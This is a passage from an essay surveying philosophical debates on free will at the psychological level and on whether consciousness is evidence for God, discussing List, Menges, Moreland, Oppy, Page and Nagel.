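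Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, looks for such a reason on behalf of compatibilists. He denies that possibilities become more real as people hold more facts fixed, because someone who held all the facts fixed, including those about the future, would have to say that only what actually happens is possible. But he accepts that anyone who ignores part of a person's situation should justify doing so. People's inability to track every atom is not enough, he argues, because freedom "is not contingent on ignorance."

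Knowles thinks List has not justified ignoring microphysical facts in particular. He would instead ignore some of the agent's psychological traits, such as her desires and values. When people excuse a bank clerk who gave money to an armed robber by saying that anyone would have done the same, they mean anyone in that situation, not anyone exactly like the clerk. The practice of excusing people thus gives a reason for choosing which facts to ignore, though this approach leads back to the traditional compatibilist idea of freedom from external compulsion.

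People may also be ignorant of facts at the agent's level. Describing Ruth as "deliberating" leaves out most of what is on her mind. A fuller psychological description might mention that she slept badly and wants to be alert for a meeting, and perhaps a complete one would leave coffee as her only possible choice. Some of the variation in behaviour that psychologists have not explained may come from thoughts and moods they did not measure. List accepts that his conclusion is provisional, but current psychology is weaker evidence for open choices than he suggests.

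If the choice is open at the agent's level, List also has to explain why the result is not luck. He distinguishes the indeterminism of chance, as when a photon may or may not pass through a half-silvered mirror, from the indeterminism of having options. Ruth's choice of tea is her own if she endorses tea, chooses it on that basis, and would not have made tea without intending to, even though coffee was also possible. This account works well when she clearly prefers tea. But if she is evenly torn, nothing at her level explains why she came to intend to make tea. The explanation is that she was in state *a* rather than *c*, and she did not choose which state she was in.

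### Whether this freedom matters for blame

Menges grants most of List's framework, including the claim that the question of alternatives belongs to the psychological level. He then asks whether alternatives of List's kind make any difference to blame. In his example, Charlie, a physicist, wants to win the Nobel Prize before Afia. Charlie comes to believe that killing her is the only way to stop her from winning the next one, has doubts, and kills her anyway. A different physical state could have realized his original desire and would have led him to spare her, so he had an alternative in List's sense.

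Another man, Dadi, has the same desire, doubts and intention, and also kills Afia. But only one physical state could have realized each of his mental states, so he had no alternative. List takes free will to be necessary for moral responsibility, which implies that Charlie may deserve blame while Dadi does not. Menges finds this implausible because the difference between the two men has no moral importance.

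The same problem arises in the tea example if *c* and *d* are impossible. If Ruth is in state *a*, she has the same thoughts and makes tea for the same reasons as before. But according to List, she is no longer free, because two states she was never in are now impossible. He could accept this result, since he says people already hold someone less responsible if her psychology leaves her only one option. But the usual examples are people whose compulsions prevent them from acting on their reasons, and Dadi weighed his reasons just as Charlie did.

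Other libertarians have a related difficulty, because two people might reason identically even though only one of them had an undetermined choice. These libertarians can at least say that the free person could have done something else from the exact state he was in, while Charlie would have needed to start from a different state to do so.

Wright objects more generally that List does not address the traditional problem. Economists and psychologists try to explain what people do, not to justify blaming them for it. An anthropologist may explain an ancient ritual by people's belief in a god without giving anyone a reason to believe in that god. Similarly, a successful theory of human behaviour might include the claim that people believe in a freedom that requires indeterminism and blame each other on that basis, even if nobody has such freedom or deserves blame.

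List told Wright in correspondence that responsibility also belongs to the agent's level, so evidence about it should come from that level. Wright agrees that responsibility belongs there, but points out that the everyday notion of it might still include a condition that physical determinism rules out. He adds that List's argument would look the same either way.

The charge is only partly fair, because van Inwagen's own definition of "free will" concerns only alternatives, and List offers an account of those. It is fairer when made in defence of sceptics such as Pereboom, who mainly ask whether anyone deserves blame.

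Menges proposes to start with that question. Philosophers would first specify a kind of blame and ask how much control a person must have for it to be fair. Physical punishment, for instance, may require more control than resentment does. Psychologists could then investigate whether people have that much control. This approach keeps List's idea that nobody should expect to find free will by studying particles. But the first step reopens the dispute between Pereboom and the compatibilists. If fair blame requires the ability to act differently given exactly the same physical past, no discovery in psychology could show that people have that ability in a deterministic world.

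## Theism as a rival explanation

List tries to find room for free choice above the level of physics, but the American philosopher J. P. Moreland thinks naturalists should give up the search. In *Consciousness and the Existence of God* (2008) and *The Recalcitrant Imago Dei* (2009), he argues that neither experience nor free choice fits into a naturalistic world, and that both are evidence for God. On his view, the most basic thing in reality is a person, and human minds exist because that person wanted other persons to exist.

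### Moreland's account of naturalism

In *J. P. Moreland on Human Persons and the Failure of Naturalism*, Vallicella explains that Moreland takes naturalism to include a theory of knowledge, a story of origins and an inventory of what exists. According to the theory of knowledge, science is the only source of knowledge, or by far the best, and scientists explain complex things from a third-person standpoint as combinations of simpler ones. The story of origins, which Moreland calls the "Grand Story", runs from physics through chemistry to evolution, and all the causes in it are events. The inventory contains the entities of physics and whatever depends on them.

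Moreland thinks naturalists accept their story of how things came to exist because they trust science, and accept their inventory of what exists because they trust both science and the story. On this view, a naturalist who adds experience to the inventory, as Chalmers does, undermines the reason for trusting the inventory.

Moreland thinks no combination of particles amounts to the feel of pain, which people know from their own case. The weight of a stone wall, by contrast, is just the sum of the weights of its stones. He thinks free choice does not fit a naturalistic picture either, because he believes in agent causation. He calls a person who chooses freely a "first mover" and holds that her motives and circumstances do not determine even the probability of what she will do.

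The Australian philosopher Graham Oppy rejects Moreland's account of naturalism. In *Consciousness, Theism and Naturalism*, he defines naturalism as the claim that there are no supernatural causes. He adds that he knows about his son's football match because he watched it, and that this knowledge is not inferior because it didn't come from science. Moreland's definition fits many physicalists, but a naturalist who never claimed that only a few kinds of things exist can accept more kinds without inconsistency.

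The appeal to free will is also weak against anyone who doubts libertarianism. Moreland says that people are directly aware of acting as first movers. Clark replies in *Tennis Without a Net* that choices might feel uncaused only because people cannot observe the workings of their own brains. Moreland's case therefore rests mainly on consciousness.

### The argument from consciousness

Moreland's argument runs roughly as follows:

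1. There are mental states, and they are not physical.
2. Something explains why they exist.
3. Personal explanation differs from scientific explanation.
4. The explanation of mental states must be of one kind or the other.
5. It is not scientific.
6. So it is personal.
7. If it is personal, it appeals to God.
8. So God explains why there are mental states.

In another version, he asks what explains the regular connections between types of brain state and types of experience.

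The distinction in premise 3 is also central to the work of the philosopher Richard Swinburne. In *Natural Theology and Orthodoxy* (2012), he says that a scientific explanation cites earlier states of affairs and laws of nature, while a personal explanation cites an agent's powers and purposes. For example, Ruth picked up the phone because she wanted to reach a doctor and had the power to move her hand. Moreland holds that a personal explanation can be complete without saying how the agent did it, especially when the action is basic, meaning that it is not done by doing something else. If God links pain to a brain state simply by intending to, there is no mechanism to describe.

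Moreland supports premise 1 with the usual arguments for dualism and adds that beliefs are about things, whereas physical states are not. Vallicella, who is sympathetic to the argument, wonders whether dispositions are an exception, since a fragile glass is in a sense directed towards breaking, even if it never breaks.

Moreland gives four reasons for premise 5:

- Similar chemical reactions occur throughout nature, but only some of them, in brains, come with experience.
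- Zombies seem possible, so the physical facts do not make experience necessary, as he thinks a scientific explanation would require.
- Causal closure would prevent non-physical mental states from affecting the body, but they plainly do affect it.
- Natural selection favours useful behaviour, which an organism could produce without being conscious.

He thinks theists have none of these problems. On their view, God is already conscious, so consciousness does not have to arise from things that lack it. The links between brains and experiences seem contingent because God could have made them differently. God, as a loving person, also has reason to create other persons.

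The philosopher Daniel Lim found a tension between Moreland's appeal to zombies and his rejection of epiphenomenalism. If a world physically just like ours could contain zombies that shout "Ouch" without feeling pain, then pain seems to contribute nothing to the shouting in our world. In *God and the Argument from Consciousness*, Moreland (2012) answers that the two worlds could match physically but differ in non-physical dispositions that God added. One of these might stop the brain state in our world from producing the shout without the pain. This removes the contradiction, but it requires something non-physical to inhibit the brain state, and physiologists have found no sign of that.

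Premises 2 and 7 are also open to doubt. Vallicella argues that an atheist could reasonably say that mental states have no explanation, since Moreland says the same of God's existence. A personal explanation might also involve several gods. Layman (2011), in *Moreland, The Recalcitrant Imago Dei*, adds that even if God freely linked C-fibres with pain, this does not explain why he chose pain rather than the taste of chocolate.

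### Whether God explains more than a basic law

Oppy thinks experience is a process in the brain, a view close to Dennett's. But he argues that even a naturalist who rejects this view has no reason to become a theist. His main point, quoted on the philosophy blog exapologist (2011), is that the naturalist must at worst accept consciousness and its connection with the brain as basic, and that Moreland also has to accept consciousness as basic because he does not explain God's consciousness by anything else.

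According to Oppy, theism also makes the explanation more complicated, because Moreland needs two kinds of reality, two kinds of causation and two parts to every human being, along with some way for them to interact. If it is hard to understand how a neural process could be an experience, Oppy thinks it doesn't help to say that the experience occurs in a supernatural realm and is somehow correlated with the neurons.

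Oppy (2011), in *Critical notice of J.P. Moreland's Consciousness and the Existence of God*, had already questioned whether theism explains anything here. By Moreland's report, Oppy imagined European explorers who reach Australia and find that the inhabitants know advanced mathematics. The explorers say this is hardly surprising, since mathematical ability already existed in God's mind, but that explanation would satisfy nobody.

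In *Oppy on the Argument from Consciousness*, Moreland (2011) replies that the explorers want to know why one society developed an ability, whereas he wants to know how there could be minds at all. He adds that a theorist isn't always entitled to avoid explaining something by calling it basic. Doing so is more acceptable when there is no rival theory. When there is one, it matters whether the thing is "natural" for each theory, meaning central to the theory or similar to what is central. He argues that consciousness is natural for theism, because God is conscious, but an awkward addition to a theory that begins with particles.

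Moreland is right that minds are less surprising in a world that began with one. But the experience we need to explain depends closely on brains, and God's mind has no brain. The philosopher Michael Martin, quoted by Internet Infidels, made the related objection to Swinburne that when a person's intention produces an action, it does so through the body. Everyday personal explanations therefore give little support to the idea of a mind that acts without a body. Chalmers's basic laws also leave the link between brain and experience unexplained, but they do not require a further mind.

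#### God and the gaps

Clark calls the appeal to God "an explanatory cheap trick". He says that scientists may one day close the gap in understanding, and that invoking a creator leaves the puzzle unexplored. Lim likewise accuses Moreland of using God to fill a gap in current knowledge.

Moreland answers that in an argument of that kind, a scientific explanation is possible but missing, whereas he argues that none is possible. This describes his argument fairly, so a naturalist cannot answer it merely by expecting science to progress. But his reasons include the possibility of zombies, which most physicalists deny. Even if he is right about science, it does not follow that God supplies an explanation, because there may be no explanation at all.

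### How likely consciousness is if there is a God

Some theists avoid this dispute by asking about probability instead of explanation. A hypothesis can gain support from something that it makes likely, even if its rival could also explain it. Let T be theism, N naturalism and C the existence of conscious creatures. If T and N are the only options, Bayes's theorem says:

P(T | C) / P(N | C) = [P(T) / P(N)] × [P(C | T) / P(C | N)]

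The first ratio on the right compares the two views' prior probabilities, meaning how probable each was before considering consciousness. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how strongly each view would lead someone to expect consciousness.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of consciousness is 0.8 if there is a God and 0.1 if there is not. The likelihood ratio is 8. For someone who starts out thinking the two views equally probable, the odds on theism become 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. For someone who starts out giving theism a 10 per cent chance, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, a probability of 47 per cent. The table, whose figures are all invented, keeps 0.8 for theism and varies the rest.

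| Probability of consciousness without God | Likelihood ratio | Result from a prior of 50% | Result from a prior of 10% | Result from a prior of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 15% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 89% | 47% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 80 | 99% | 90% | 7% |

The evidence favours theism in every row, but someone who thought theism extremely unlikely to begin with would still reject it. Oppy puts its prior probability close to zero. Moreland replies that the probability of consciousness under naturalism is also close to zero, which could make up for a low prior. But two probabilities near zero can differ by a factor of a million, and neither philosopher can measure them. Oppy also objects that calling consciousness a brute fact under naturalism does not make it improbable. Moreland answers that naturalism gives no grounds for predicting irreducible consciousness, so a naturalist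 should expect there to be none.

#### Swinburne's laws and Page's programs

Swinburne treats theism as a very general theory and judges it as scientists judge theirs, by whether it is simple and leads people to expect what they observe. Swinburne (2015) argues in *The argument from souls to God* that connecting brain events with mental events would take an enormous number of separate laws, and that such laws would be very improbable unless God had made them. He thinks God has reason to create human beings because their ability to choose between good and evil is a kind of goodness that God lacks. Chalmers would reply that a few simple laws may be enough. Nobody has found either set of laws, so it is hard to say how improbable they are.

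Page (2020), in *Arguing to Theism from Consciousness*, tries to make the argument from consciousness to theism work whether materialism, dualism or panpsychism is true. He starts with equal priors for theism and naturalism, and gives consciousness a probability of 0.75 under theism and 0.5 under naturalism. This raises the probability of theism only from 0.5 to 0.6, because God might have created nothing, and some worlds without God might have laws that produce consciousness easily.

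Page therefore takes the actual laws of nature as given, which rules out both possibilities. He then thinks consciousness is very likely if there is a God, because God would want relationships with other beings, and very unlikely otherwise. Oppy had answered Moreland on this point by saying that some people have no interest in relationships or in having children. Page replies that God, unlike them, is perfectly loving.

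Page uses an argument from Pruss to show that consciousness would be unlikely without God. Most people would have no moral qualms about running 100 billion short, randomly generated computer programs on an isolated machine. They must think it unlikely that any of the programs would be conscious, since a conscious program might be in terrible pain. Evolution has produced only about five billion species, so if their brains were like random programs, we would expect none to be conscious.

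Page acknowledges that natural selection is not random, but says it selects for fitness, not consciousness. This is less persuasive if consciousness consists in a useful kind of processing, as in global workspace theory. Most random programs do not perform that kind of processing.

Page's argument also depends on which laws he may take as given. If they include laws linking brains with experience, consciousness is no less likely without God once suitable brains exist. He considers restricting them to physical laws, and dismisses as ad hoc an undiscovered law that produces consciousness. A naturalistic dualist will answer that experience itself is the evidence for such a law.

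Finally, the evidence includes what experiences are like. If a loving God would probably create conscious beings, one might expect such a God to spare them much of their pain. Page accepts that other evidence, including evil, affects the overall probability of theism. Consciousness may therefore give theism some support without making it more likely than naturalism.

### Nagel's purposive laws

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Thomas Nagel argues that materialism cannot explain consciousness, reasoning or value, but he is an atheist and does not use God to explain them. Law & Liberty reports that he wants a secular theory and finds it inelegant to suppose that someone intervened in nature to produce conscious beings. He suggests instead that the universe's laws favour the development of life and mind.

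Yates (2013), reviewing Nagel's *Mind and Cosmos*, sets out the problem these laws are meant to solve. Evolutionary biologists might explain how brains came to work as they do, while separate principles connect the workings of brains with experience. Neither explanation refers to the other, so it looks like a coincidence that evolution produced the kind of brain that gives rise to experience. Nagel's laws would remove the coincidence. He supposes that physics leaves several futures open, and that those leading towards life and mind are more probable than physics alone implies, because they lead there.

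Nagel's critics mostly reject the demand for such an explanation. In *Do You Only Have a Brain?* (The Nation), Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg object to his claim that explaining an event means showing why it was likely. About 1 per cent of children born to women over 40 have Down syndrome. The mother's age can help explain why a particular child has it, even though nobody could have predicted the condition. Feser (2012) quotes the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who points out that Evelyn Marie Adams won the New Jersey lottery twice within four months in the mid-1980s. Nagel accepts that some events are flukes, and Sober asks why consciousness must be different.

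Yates adds that what counts as too remarkable to be a coincidence may depend on people's attitudes. These are good reasons to doubt that consciousness must have been likely, but they do not show that it was a coincidence. Someone who already thinks experience is irreducible may still prefer a theory that connects it with the history of life.

Nagel's proposal has very little detail. He does not say how much his laws change the probabilities, so he is open to the request Carroll makes of anyone who thinks the mind affects matter, which is to supply the equations. The laws also conflict with any version of causal closure that applies to probabilities.

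Even so, Nagel's idea of purposive laws is a problem for the theists' arguments. Moreland's premise 4 allows only a personal explanation or a scientific one of the usual kind, and Nagel's is neither. Page sets purposive laws aside because few naturalists accept them, but anyone who takes them seriously must give them some share of the probability. Consciousness would then support both purposive laws and theism. A theist can at least say that the world favours minds because God wanted them. Leiter and Weisberg complain that Nagel never makes clear what a purpose in nature would be if nobody had it.
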